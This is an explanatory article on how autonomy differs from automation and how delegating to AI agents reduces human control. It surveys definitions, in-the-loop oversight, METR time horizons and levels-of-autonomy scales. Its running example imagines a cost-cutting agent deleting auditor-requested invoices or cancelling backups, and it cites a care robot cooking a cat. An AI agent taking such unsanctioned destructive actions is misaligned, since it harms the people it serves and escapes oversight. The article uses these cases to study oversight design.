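# Automation and autonomy: how delegating tasks to autonomous agents reduces direct human control

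## Machines that act for people: the background

In automation, a machine follows a procedure whose steps and conditions people set in advance, as a washing machine or payroll program does. An autonomous agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself, so it makes some decisions that a person would otherwise make. Since 2025, companies have sold such agents as everyday products, built on the same AI models as chatbots, and people use them to write software, answer customers and run errands online. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much control people lose when they delegate tasks to agents, and about when that loss should cause concern.

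Suppose a company rents storage for its files and the bill is growing. The company could use a script, a short program that runs every night and deletes every file older than 90 days. Or it could give an AI agent access to the storage account and the instruction "keep storage costs down".

Then the accounts department copies a folder of five-year-old invoices onto the drive because an auditor has asked for them. Nobody planned for such a folder when setting up either remedy. The script deletes the invoices that night. Its rule has a condition on age but none on importance, so the deletion was inevitable. The mistake is a bad one, but anyone who had read the rule could have predicted it and would know which line to change to prevent another.

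It's much harder to predict what the agent will do. It might open a few files, find the auditor's letter among them and leave the folder alone. It might compress the folder, move it to cheaper storage, or write to the accounts department and ask. It might also delete the invoices. The instruction to keep storage costs down allows all of these, as well as actions that have nothing to do with old files, such as cancelling the company's second backup, which may well save the most money. But people want an agent because it might also discover, for example, that most of the bill comes from two-week-old video recordings, which the script won't touch for another 76 days.

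IEEE's *Autonomy*, an introductory page from the engineers' professional association, describes the same trade in general terms. An automated system performs correctly only when conditions match the scenario its programmers had in mind, which makes it predictable and lets engineers test it exhaustively. An autonomous system adjusts when circumstances depart from expectations, and engineers then need new ways of checking it, because they can't list in advance everything it may do. (Rival definitions of autonomy draw the border in different places, and most treat it as a matter of degree.)

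### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly this definition but notes that the field has not agreed on one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more than most about how people use agents.

Developers build an agent around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only answer by itself, so developers connect it to other software. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to list the contents of a folder, that software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. The model reads the result and writes its next request. The cycle repeats until the task is finished, the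 agent stops to ask a person something, or it reaches a limit such as a maximum number of steps. In the storage case, the agent might request a list of the largest folders, find the video recordings, look up the price of slower storage, move the recordings there and check the new bill, without anyone having specified those steps in advance.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails, and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. People can set limits at each of these. Users of Anthropic's products can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. The storage company could let its agent read everything, require a person's approval before any deletion, and block all access to the backups. A block enforced by software is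 firmer than a written instruction, which the model has to interpret.

When an agent reaches a folder its user didn't foresee, the result depends a lot on whether it stops to ask. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent has no information about the cap. It might then pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy from the shared drive. An agent can look up missing information, but only the user can settle questions of preference or intent. With the invoice folder, the agent could find out that an auditor wants the invoices, but the company has to decide whether next year's copies are worth paying for. Anthropic trains its models to pause when a situation is ambiguous, though an agent that asks about everything saves no work. It calls getting agents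 to pursue what users actually want one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

A system can use a language model without being an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which programmers fix the sequence of steps and call the model at set points. If the nightly script used a model to label each old folder "keep" or "delete" and then acted on the label, it would be a workflow. The model would judge which folders to delete, possibly badly, but it couldn't choose to delete the video recordings or the backups instead.

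### Supervisors and the loop

Someone who hands a task to a machine often stays on as its supervisor. They set the machine up, watch what it does, notice when something is going wrong, and correct it, override it or switch it off. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, specified in a 2003 design standard that an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent and output, report its own failures, and allow manual override. The standard also forbids designs that remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails.

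Engineers and lawyers describe the supervisor's position with the image of a loop, the repeating cycle in which a machine takes in information and acts on it:

- A person is in the loop if the machine needs that person's approval for each action. The storage agent proposes to delete the invoices and waits for a yes.
- A person is on the loop if the machine acts without waiting while the person watches and can intervene. The agent deletes, and an administrator following the log can halt it.
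- A person is out of the loop if neither holds. The agent deletes, and somebody finds out when the auditor calls.

This vocabulary is widely used in large part because of the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch, in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, sorted robotic weapons by whether they can select targets and use force only on a human command, under a human who can override them, or with no human input. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on the US Department of Defense, defines the terms more loosely, in a way that also fits other machines: a human is directly involved in a process, oversees an otherwise automated process, or is absent from it.

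These labels describe a formal arrangement, which may give the person little real control. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a person on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the person might as well have been absent. The FAA standard also uses "out of the loop" to describe a state of attention. A pilot who has to spend a lot of effort adjusting the automation loses touch with the minute-to-minute running of the flight, even while formally in command. That pilot may be poorly prepared to respond if something abnormal happens.

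### From looms to language models

Industrial machines first took over physical work, along with some of the decisions involved. On the looms that Joseph Marie Jacquard introduced in France in the early 1800s, punched cards determined which threads the machine lifted, so a person had to set the whole pattern before weaving began. The governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in 1788 responded to changes in the engine's speed. Its weighted arms swung outward as the engine sped up and partly closed the steam valve. The response was always the same, because its designer had fixed it in advance. Much automation, including the thermostat, also reacts to changing conditions in a way its designer chose.

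In the twentieth century the same principle spread to refineries, power stations and aircraft. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in 1914, and by the 1980s flight computers could steer an airliner along most of its route. People in cockpits and control rooms spent less time steering and more time programming and monitoring the machines. By 2003 the FAA had several decades of research to draw on, much of it discouraging. Automation often failed to reduce workload. Poorly designed systems added work during take-off and landing, when pilots were already busy, and removed it during the cruise, when they had little to do. In its standard, the FAA also warns of boredom and complacency.

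Software agents arrived in the 1990s. Pattie Maes and her group at MIT built programs that sorted email and scheduled meetings by imitating what their user usually did. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted on its prediction when its confidence was above the higher threshold, and only made a suggestion when its confidence fell between the two. The question of when a program should act and when it should ask is therefore about thirty years old. But each of these agents could perform only a handful of actions, and users could not assign it a new kind of task by describing the task in a sentence.

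Language models removed that restriction. In an example from Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), an agent asked to "help plan my wedding" might research venues and suppliers, compare prices and availability, and draw up timelines and budgets. Programmers took up such agents first and still use them heavily. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that outside developers' agents took through Anthropic's models. In a later study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of projects showing signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

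### How long agents work alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It's also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a human needs:

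$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $\beta$ describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A time horizon of two hours therefore means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

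OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

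The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a horizon of 16 hours would not mean that an agent runs by itself for 16 hours. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. Each task is self-contained and has a result that software can score, and the human times come from people new to the problem, who are slower than someone doing the same thing in their own job. METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. "Keep storage costs down" is an example of messy work, although each of its steps is easy.

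Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. In the months around the start of 2026, the median was about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. At the time, METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models had a time horizon of nearly five hours. People were giving agents much less autonomy than the agents could apparently handle.

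That has been changing, at least inside AI companies. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day in October 2026, because each researcher runs several agents at once. The agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have become better at picking tasks that agents can do.

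The longest single effort so far described in any detail began in August 2026, when a small team at Anthropic set Claude to work on a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. Dozens of agents shared it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The Anthropic technical report records that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics.

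The team does not seem to have lost control of anything important in those 11 days. They had stated the theorem exactly, and Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, so it hardly mattered which route the agents took. The storage company is in a worse position, even though its task is trivial by comparison. It can see from the bill that it is spending less, but not that the invoices are gone. It never told the agent to keep them because nobody had thought of them. Someone writing a script at least has to decide what it will delete. What does a person give up by stating a goal instead of a procedure, and when does that matter?

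## How automation differs from autonomy

The storage agent differs from the nightly script in several ways. It has a goal instead of a rule, and it may not treat the same files the same way twice. It can explain its reasons, and it can run unsupervised for hours if the company allows it. Different researchers have chosen each of these features as the one that makes a machine autonomous, and they disagree even about machines as familiar as a lift.

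Six machines illustrate where the proposals differ. A simple thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature. A lift collects calls from several floors, answers them in an order its programmers set, and returns to the ground floor when idle. A landmine explodes under a person's weight. A chess engine searches possible moves and plays the one it rates highest. A robotaxi takes a passenger to an address without a driver. The storage agent has instructions to keep costs down.

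### The rival criteria

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how they turn input into output. An automated system follows if-then-else rules, so the same input always gives the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system uses probabilistic reasoning to estimate the best course of action from its sensor data, and it may respond differently to the same input. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, adds that automated systems apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, while autonomous ones must interpret unstructured surroundings, generate alternatives and decide under uncertainty.

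By this criterion, the robotaxi is autonomous, while the thermostat, the lift and the mine are not. The robotaxi has to estimate where every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will be in a few seconds, because it has no time to work this out exactly. The chess engine fits both categories. The board is unambiguous and an engine can return the same move every time, but it can't search most games to the end, so it has to estimate which move is best.

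Repeatability seems to be the weaker half of the test. A script that deleted a random tenth of all old files would behave differently every night, but nobody would call it autonomous. Engineers can make a language model largely repeatable by having it always pick the most likely next word. The storage agent would then treat identical drives the same way, but the company would be no better at predicting how it would treat them.

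In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, the control engineer Antsaklis defines autonomy by what a machine achieves, regardless of how. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can reach all the goals despite all the uncertainties, without outside help. Uncertainty is essential because if engineers knew everything about the machine and its surroundings, they could program each step beforehand and the machine would have nothing to work out. Antsaklis compares an airport train with a car in a city. The train runs on closed rails, and little varies except the flow of passengers, whereas the car has to cope with traffic lights, weather and people stepping into the road. Both can be autonomous, but the car needs far more autonomy to reach its destination.

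A lift is much like the airport train, so it has a little autonomy in this sense. So does a simple thermostat, although its owner has to adjust it when leaving the house or going to bed. A smart thermostat that detects whether anyone is at home has more, because it keeps people comfortable with fewer interventions. The landmine counts as autonomous if the goal is to explode under anyone who steps on it, but not if the goal is to stop only enemy soldiers, because it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. Antsaklis accepts that the same system may be autonomous or not, depending on the goals and uncertainties someone specifies.

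acatech, Germany's national academy of engineering, set a narrower condition in 2017. According to bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, acatech reserved the word for a system that can reach a predetermined goal independently and in a way adapted to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. That excludes the thermostat and the lift, whose programmers settled everything they do. Independence from people is not enough, as bidt points out, because fire alarms and airbags have had it for a long time. Autonomous systems take on tasks so complex that nobody can write down in advance what to do in each situation. An international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, goes further and requires that a system be able to modify its own goal or its intended domain of use. Hardly any machine would pass, and bidt notes the conflict with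 the many definitions in which people supply the goal.

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguish autonomy from automation by whether a machine can, at the very least, change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment, such as the values inside a neural network. A landmine doesn't meet this condition because it has no goal and only reacts to a trigger, and a simple thermostat seems to fail for the same reason. A chess engine meets it, since it works through enormous numbers of positions without anyone intervening. A lift probably does too if it keeps a list of waiting calls and goes downstairs after a few idle minutes without anyone pressing a button.

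The lift would not be a problem for Taddeo and Blanchard, because they accept that systems with fixed rules can be autonomous. They treat adaptability, the ability to change those rules, as a separate and optional feature. A thermostat that learns a household's habits has some adaptability. They also think adaptability is the feature that makes such machines hard to predict, which suggests that a person handing over a task has more reason to ask about adaptability than about autonomy in their sense.

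Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, an opinion piece in an aviation magazine, defines autonomy by whether anyone supervises the machine, regardless of how it works. A machine performs a task autonomously when nobody is both able and willing to intervene. In Newman's words, "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy". Newman rejects the objection that a lift is too simple to count, since any cut-off for complexity would be arbitrary. The lift, the thermostat and the mine are therefore all autonomous, as is the nightly script, which runs while everyone is asleep. The storage agent stops being autonomous as soon as an administrator watches it, ready to switch it off. This classification is unhelpful for predicting what the two programs will do, because the agent is harder to predict than the script. Taddeo and Blanchard leave supervision out of their definition for a different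 reason. They argue that a machine may be able to work entirely alone and still do so under human control, and that how much control people should keep is partly a moral question.

In the eighteenth century, long before engineers used the word, Immanuel Kant took autonomy to mean self-government by reason. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) builds a test on that tradition. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons, as well as physical causes, can explain it. A mosquito's bite does not qualify, because nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito considered its hunger and decided to bite. The reasons must also be coherent. If a reason justifies an act for one agent, it justifies the act for every agent to whom it applies, so nobody can coherently act on a reason that would no longer hold if everyone acted on it. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance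 that uses its siren to save time on routine trips. If all ambulances did this, drivers would ignore sirens and no ambulance would save any time. Behaviour that rests on such incoherent reasons is not action, so Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically.

The last step is hard to accept without also accepting much of Kant's philosophy. When somebody tells a convenient lie, the convenience seems to explain the lie well enough, whether or not the policy could work if everyone adopted it. The criterion also rules out nearly all present machines. The lift follows rules that somebody else wrote. According to Hooker and Kim, the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. The same would apply to a robotaxi. The storage agent is harder to place because it can write out its reasons before it acts. It is difficult to tell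 whether those written reasons led to the deletion or merely accompanied it, and the answer may vary from one deletion to the next.

Hooker and Kim identify a real danger in machines that are independent but not autonomous in their sense. Such a machine finds its own means to the goal it was given, without understanding why some means are unacceptable. Their example is a care robot that microwaves its owner's cat to prepare dinner. A storage agent that cancels the backups to save money would make much the same mistake.

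| Machine | Decides under uncertainty | Reaches a goal by itself | Changes its own internal state | Works unsupervised | Acts for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Slightly | No | Yes | No |
| Lift | No | Slightly | Probably | Yes | No |
| Landmine | No | Depends on the goal named | No | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | Partly | Yes | Yes | Depends on who picks the move | No |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on remote staff | No |
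| Storage agent | Yes | Yes, if the goal is a lower bill | Yes | Depends on the company | Unsettled |

### Why the criteria disagree

No two columns match, and the supervision column is nearly the reverse of the uncertainty column. People tend to leave simple machines alone because they know what those machines will do, and they watch the complicated ones.

*Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on the defence website War on the Rocks, explains much of the confusion about autonomy by separating two uses of the word. In one, autonomy describes a machine's relationship to a human controller. In the other, it is the top of a scale of complexity that runs from "automatic" through "automated" to "autonomous", with no clear boundaries between them. On this scale, an old mechanical thermostat is automatic, a programmable one is automated and a learning one is autonomous. Self-driving cars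 count as automated because they follow rules, although Cummings classes them as autonomous because they guess. The two descriptions are compatible, since a car can follow rules for guessing. The American think tank CNAS (2015) also treats supervision and machine intelligence as separate dimensions. A buried landmine has almost no complexity but operates without a supervisor, while a chess engine that suggests moves to a grandmaster is very complex but leaves the decisions to the player.

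Koniar (2024), in *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that neither of these uses, as it stands, could serve as a basis for regulating weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions from states and international bodies. NATO's roughly combines those of Cummings and Antsaklis. Under it, an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one decides and acts to accomplish goals by a potentially unpredictable route. Britain required that an autonomous system understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard thought no machine could do or was likely to do. Governments have an interest in the definition because a threshold that high lets them renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything they are building.

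### What a machine can do and what it may do

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday meanings of "autonomy", which helps explain much of the table. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when a patient recovers enough to live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. Either can exist without the other. A machine may be capable of a task that its owners never let it do alone, or it may be free to act on its own in a task it cannot do.

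Antsaklis's definition of autonomy is mostly about self-sufficiency, since a machine that fails at its goals is not autonomous with respect to them, however free it is. Newman's definition is based only on self-directedness. The two therefore lead to very different conclusions about a mine, which has as much freedom as a machine could have but very little ability.

A machine can be given more or less freedom than its abilities justify. Bradshaw and colleagues call the first "over-trust" and the second "under-reliance". Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which had advanced autonomous capabilities but were micromanaged by a sizeable team of engineers because NASA did not fully trust them and failure would have had serious consequences. That may still have been a sensible choice, since a rover that got stuck on Mars could not be rescued. Calling this caution "under-reliance"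 also assumes knowledge of the rovers' abilities that NASA could not have had before trying them.

People can also rely on agents too much or too little. A company over-trusts its storage agent if it lets the agent delete anything when the agent can't recognise an auditor's folder, and it probably under-relies on the agent if it insists on approving each look inside a folder. An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as the time horizon METR estimated for it, and few people would leave an employee unsupervised with that failure rate. The gap between these horizons and the short stretches that people let Claude Code work may therefore reflect less under-reliance than it appears to.

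Even when a machine's freedom matches its ability, if it has a lot of both, the people around it may no longer be able to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow the phrase "strong silent automation" for this problem. They want designers to make machines observable and open to redirection as well as competent, because people who can't follow a machine's work can't coordinate with it or correct it.

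### Whether to use the word at all

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that "autonomous system" is a misnomer, because no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation. Yet even the simplest device seems autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A thermostat works well in a living room, but it wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. Autonomy therefore describes how a machine, a task and a situation fit together, rather than a component that engineers can install. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which concluded in 2012 that machines are no more fully autonomous than soldiers are, and that people supervise every machine to some degree.

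SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation, avoids the word "autonomous" for practical reasons. Roboticists originally used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Over time people stretched it to cover everything such a system does, until it meant little more than "automated". Some now apply it only to cars that can drive themselves anywhere, others to any car with some driving automation, and some American states have legal definitions that fall in between. The word also doesn't show whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE International would call a driving system cooperative if it needs to exchange information with other vehicles or a control centre for important functions.

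A further objection comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-government. According to SAE International, even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE publication, reported a similar explanation from an engineer, who said that systems still in development are also programmed and that none sets its own goals. SAE International also recommends against the term "automated vehicle", because the automation applies to driving and not to the car. The same car may park without help but need a driver's constant attention on the motorway.

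Every computer program runs on an algorithm, including the storage agent, so the argument from algorithms can't distinguish an agent from a script. A system can also obey a command while making most of the decisions itself. A passenger who names an address has decided where the robotaxi will go, and SAE International treats decisions about whether, when and where to travel as the user's. But it allows that in a ride-hailing fleet the software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, in line with the dispatcher's purposes. If the purpose is to keep waiting times short, a car may obey by driving empty across the city to a district that no person picked.

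It is reasonable to keep the word "autonomous". Antsaklis compares it to "optimal". Anything is optimal by some measure and nothing is optimal without qualification, but mathematicians still use the word because they specify what they are optimising and under which constraints. People who call a machine autonomous can likewise specify the task and the conditions. The Defense Science Board's comparison with soldiers can also support keeping the word. No soldier is fully autonomous, but an army can give one soldier more autonomy than another, and everybody understands the difference. Bradshaw and colleagues are right that no machine is autonomous at everything, but this is an objection only to using the word without qualification.

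The roboticists' original sense of "autonomy" is also worth keeping, since "ability and authority" means nearly the same as self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Without such a word, "automation" would have to cover both a script that deletes old files and an agent that decides whether files are the problem. SAE International can use one term because its standard covers only driving and specifies who does each part of it. Someone who tells an agent to keep costs down has no such list of who does what.

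### What the delegator left undecided

For questions of control, the most useful distinction is how much the delegator, the person or organisation handing over the task, left for the machine to decide. This is close to the contrast between a given procedure and a given goal in Antsaklis and acatech, but it doesn't require that the machine succeed, and it is a matter of degree. (Researchers who study delegation have a more formal version, in which handing over a goal and leaving the means open is "open delegation".)

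Automated and autonomous systems differ in how much they are left to decide. A simple thermostat has nothing to decide once its owner sets the temperature, and neither does a lift, because its programmers already fixed how it chooses between calls. A chess engine chooses every move, but only from those the rules allow. A robotaxi's passenger chooses the destination and leaves the speed, the lane and usually the route to the car. A company that uses an agent to reduce its storage bill leaves it to decide which files to remove, whether to remove any, whether backups count as storage, and how much inconvenience the savings are worth. A nightly script that removes files by a fixed rule decides none of this, and the rule determines what happens even to invoices that nobody had considered.

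This distinction has some practical advantages over the others. A delegator can apply it before handing anything over, without knowing whether the machine uses probabilities or alters its internal states. They can also change the result by giving narrower instructions. The company could tell the agent to move old recordings to cheaper storage and touch nothing else, which would turn most of the task back into a procedure. The result also stays the same whether or not an administrator is watching. Newman cites machines on Mars, which nobody can supervise from moment to moment because signals take too long to arrive. NASA's engineers still kept a great deal of control over the rovers by deciding so much on Earth.

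The distinction doesn't cover whether the machine is competent, whether anyone can stop it, or what is at stake, all of which matter for control. A landmine makes no decisions, yet the person who lays it has no say afterwards over who steps on it. A machine that learns on the job may also change the rules that its owner relied on when handing over the task. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a United Nations research institute's warning that a weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system that was tested.

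It is also hard to define "much". Counting choices would wrongly rank a chess engine above the storage agent, because the engine considers more options in a second than the agent does in a week, though none of them affects anything off the board. A better measure would have to weigh what each choice can affect and whether anyone can reverse it.

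## Scales for measuring autonomy

The best-known scales of autonomy don't weigh a machine's choices by what they affect. They describe how a person and a machine share the work, which is easier to observe. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the most influential one while studying underwater vehicles that people on the surface control remotely. Such a vehicle has cameras and a mechanical arm. The operator can move the arm directly, or can leave part of a job to a computer, such as unscrewing a nut, and take over again once the nut is loose. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten ways of sharing a decision, which engineers usually summarise like this:

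1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
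9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of not responding. Suppose the storage agent proposes to delete the auditor's invoices while the administrator is on holiday. At level 5 the agent keeps the folder because it needs approval to delete it. At level 6 it deletes the folder when the time runs out, unless someone has objected. From level 7 onwards the administrator can't prevent a deletion, and the levels differ mainly in how likely anyone is to hear about it.

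### Rating four functions separately

A single number is a poor description of a machine that does several kinds of work. Sheridan returned to this problem two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Within one system, each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital heart monitor gathers information automatically and may recognise an abnormal rhythm, but it leaves the treatment to a doctor. An implanted defibrillator performs all four functions, including delivering the electric shock.

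Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. A designer chooses a level of automation for each function, then considers the effects on the people involved: how hard they have to think, how well they understand what is going on, and whether they become complacent or lose skills. The designer then weighs the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The effects on people matter so much because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an administrator who used to pick files for deletion now reads an agent's requests, which may be duller work.

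These effects don't rise or fall steadily as the level goes up. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) reports an experiment in which people performed a simulated control task with varying amounts of help from a computer. They did worse when they and the computer came up with options together than when either did so alone, so the middle of a scale isn't necessarily a safe compromise. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, argue that models of types and levels may fail to describe what operators do in complex workplaces, and that researchers should move away from artificial tasks.

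### Who takes over the car

SAE International's J3016 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels of driving automation. The levels are based on who drives and who takes over if the system can't continue.

| Level | What the system does | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most gives warnings or momentary help | The driver, who is driving anyway |
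| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving, within set conditions | A person, when the system requests it |
| 4, high | Does all the driving, within set conditions | The system |
| 5, full | Does all the driving, wherever a person could | The system |

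If heavy rain blinds a car's sensors on the motorway, a driver at level 2 should already be watching the road and can carry on. At level 3, the person may have been looking elsewhere but has to start driving when the car prompts them. At level 4, the car must bring itself to safety, for example by pulling over, even if everyone inside is asleep. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer language on the distinction between levels 3 and 4 among the chief changes in the 2021 edition.

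The levels apply to whichever feature is in use, so a car can change level several times on one trip. They also describe the role that the design assigns to a person, so they can't show whether that person is paying attention. If a driver using level 1 cruise control stops watching the road, SAE International still counts them as the driver.

A vehicle's level of automation is a poor guide to its ability. A robotaxi that crosses a city in rush hour has a much harder job than a shuttle that circles a quiet campus, but both can be at level 4 because neither needs a person to take over within its own area.

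### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels correspond to five roles for the user. The paper compares these roles using a hypothetical agent, with the same model and tools at every level, whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

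As an operator, the user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes code when the user wants help. As a collaborator, the user draws up a plan with the agent and divides the tasks. Each can work separately, but the user can edit what the agent writes or take over its part at any time.

When the user is a consultant, the agent does most of the planning and work. It asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. The agent turns to an approver only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs permission for a consequential action. It might ask an approver to confirm the format it chose for the final report, whereas it would ask a consultant what the report should achieve. An observer can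 only read a log of the agent's activity and switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of an agent whose user only observes it will outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that a user's contributions would introduce errors, and for agents in a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent whose user is an approver can therefore be rated less autonomous than one whose user is an observer, even though no person is involved.

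### One agent at two levels

Suppose the storage company at first requires its agent to ask the administrator before each deletion. After a few months it drops the requirement, and the agent chooses what to delete, deletes it without asking, and sends a list every morning. The table classifies both arrangements, first by the model of Parasuraman and colleagues and then by the five roles. The numbers are from the ten-level scale and apply to the choice of what to delete.

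| | Asks before each deletion | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Automatic | Automatic |
| Choosing what to delete | Level 5: acts if the administrator approves | Level 7: acts, then informs the administrator |
| Deleting | Automatic | Automatic |
| Administrator's role | Approver | Observer |

Only one of the four functions changes. The agent carries out the deletion in both cases, but the administrator approves it only in the first. The administrator is strictly an observer only if the off-switch is their only control. If they can reply "leave the accounts folders alone" and the agent complies, they are closer to a consultant.

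The first arrangement is halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It is on the second-highest of the five levels in Feng and colleagues' framework because the agent already opens folders, compares prices and settles on a plan without consulting anyone. If it also had to ask before each of those steps, Feng and colleagues would consider its autonomy low.

The agent is equally capable in both arrangements, because the company changed one permission but not the model, the tools or the files. It is no better at recognising an auditor's folder in one arrangement than in the other, and it would get the same score on a test of finding and removing old files. The invoices are safer in the first arrangement only if the administrator recognises them in the request.

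For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They also distinguish both from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the actions available to the agent. In one of their examples, an agent that can use only a calculator but constantly runs calculations in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Another agent, which has many tools but stops to ask for its user's feedback, has more agency and less autonomy. The storage company could reduce its agent's capability by using a weaker model, its agency by removing the deletion tool, or its autonomy by requiring more approvals.

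Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a helper begins to approve or reject its actions, then offers advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level. But a better model would need less help and so reach a higher level, even if its developers hadn't changed when it asks for help. The procedure seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle (its self-sufficiency) more than how much its developers gave it.

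A low autonomy level doesn't guarantee low risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval to do it. If the user only has to click "approve", the risks are similar.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommends that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The armed services had spent a lot of time and money defining these levels, and had turned them into roadmaps that treated each level as a milestone towards the next. The board thought this misread Sheridan, whose levels describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission.

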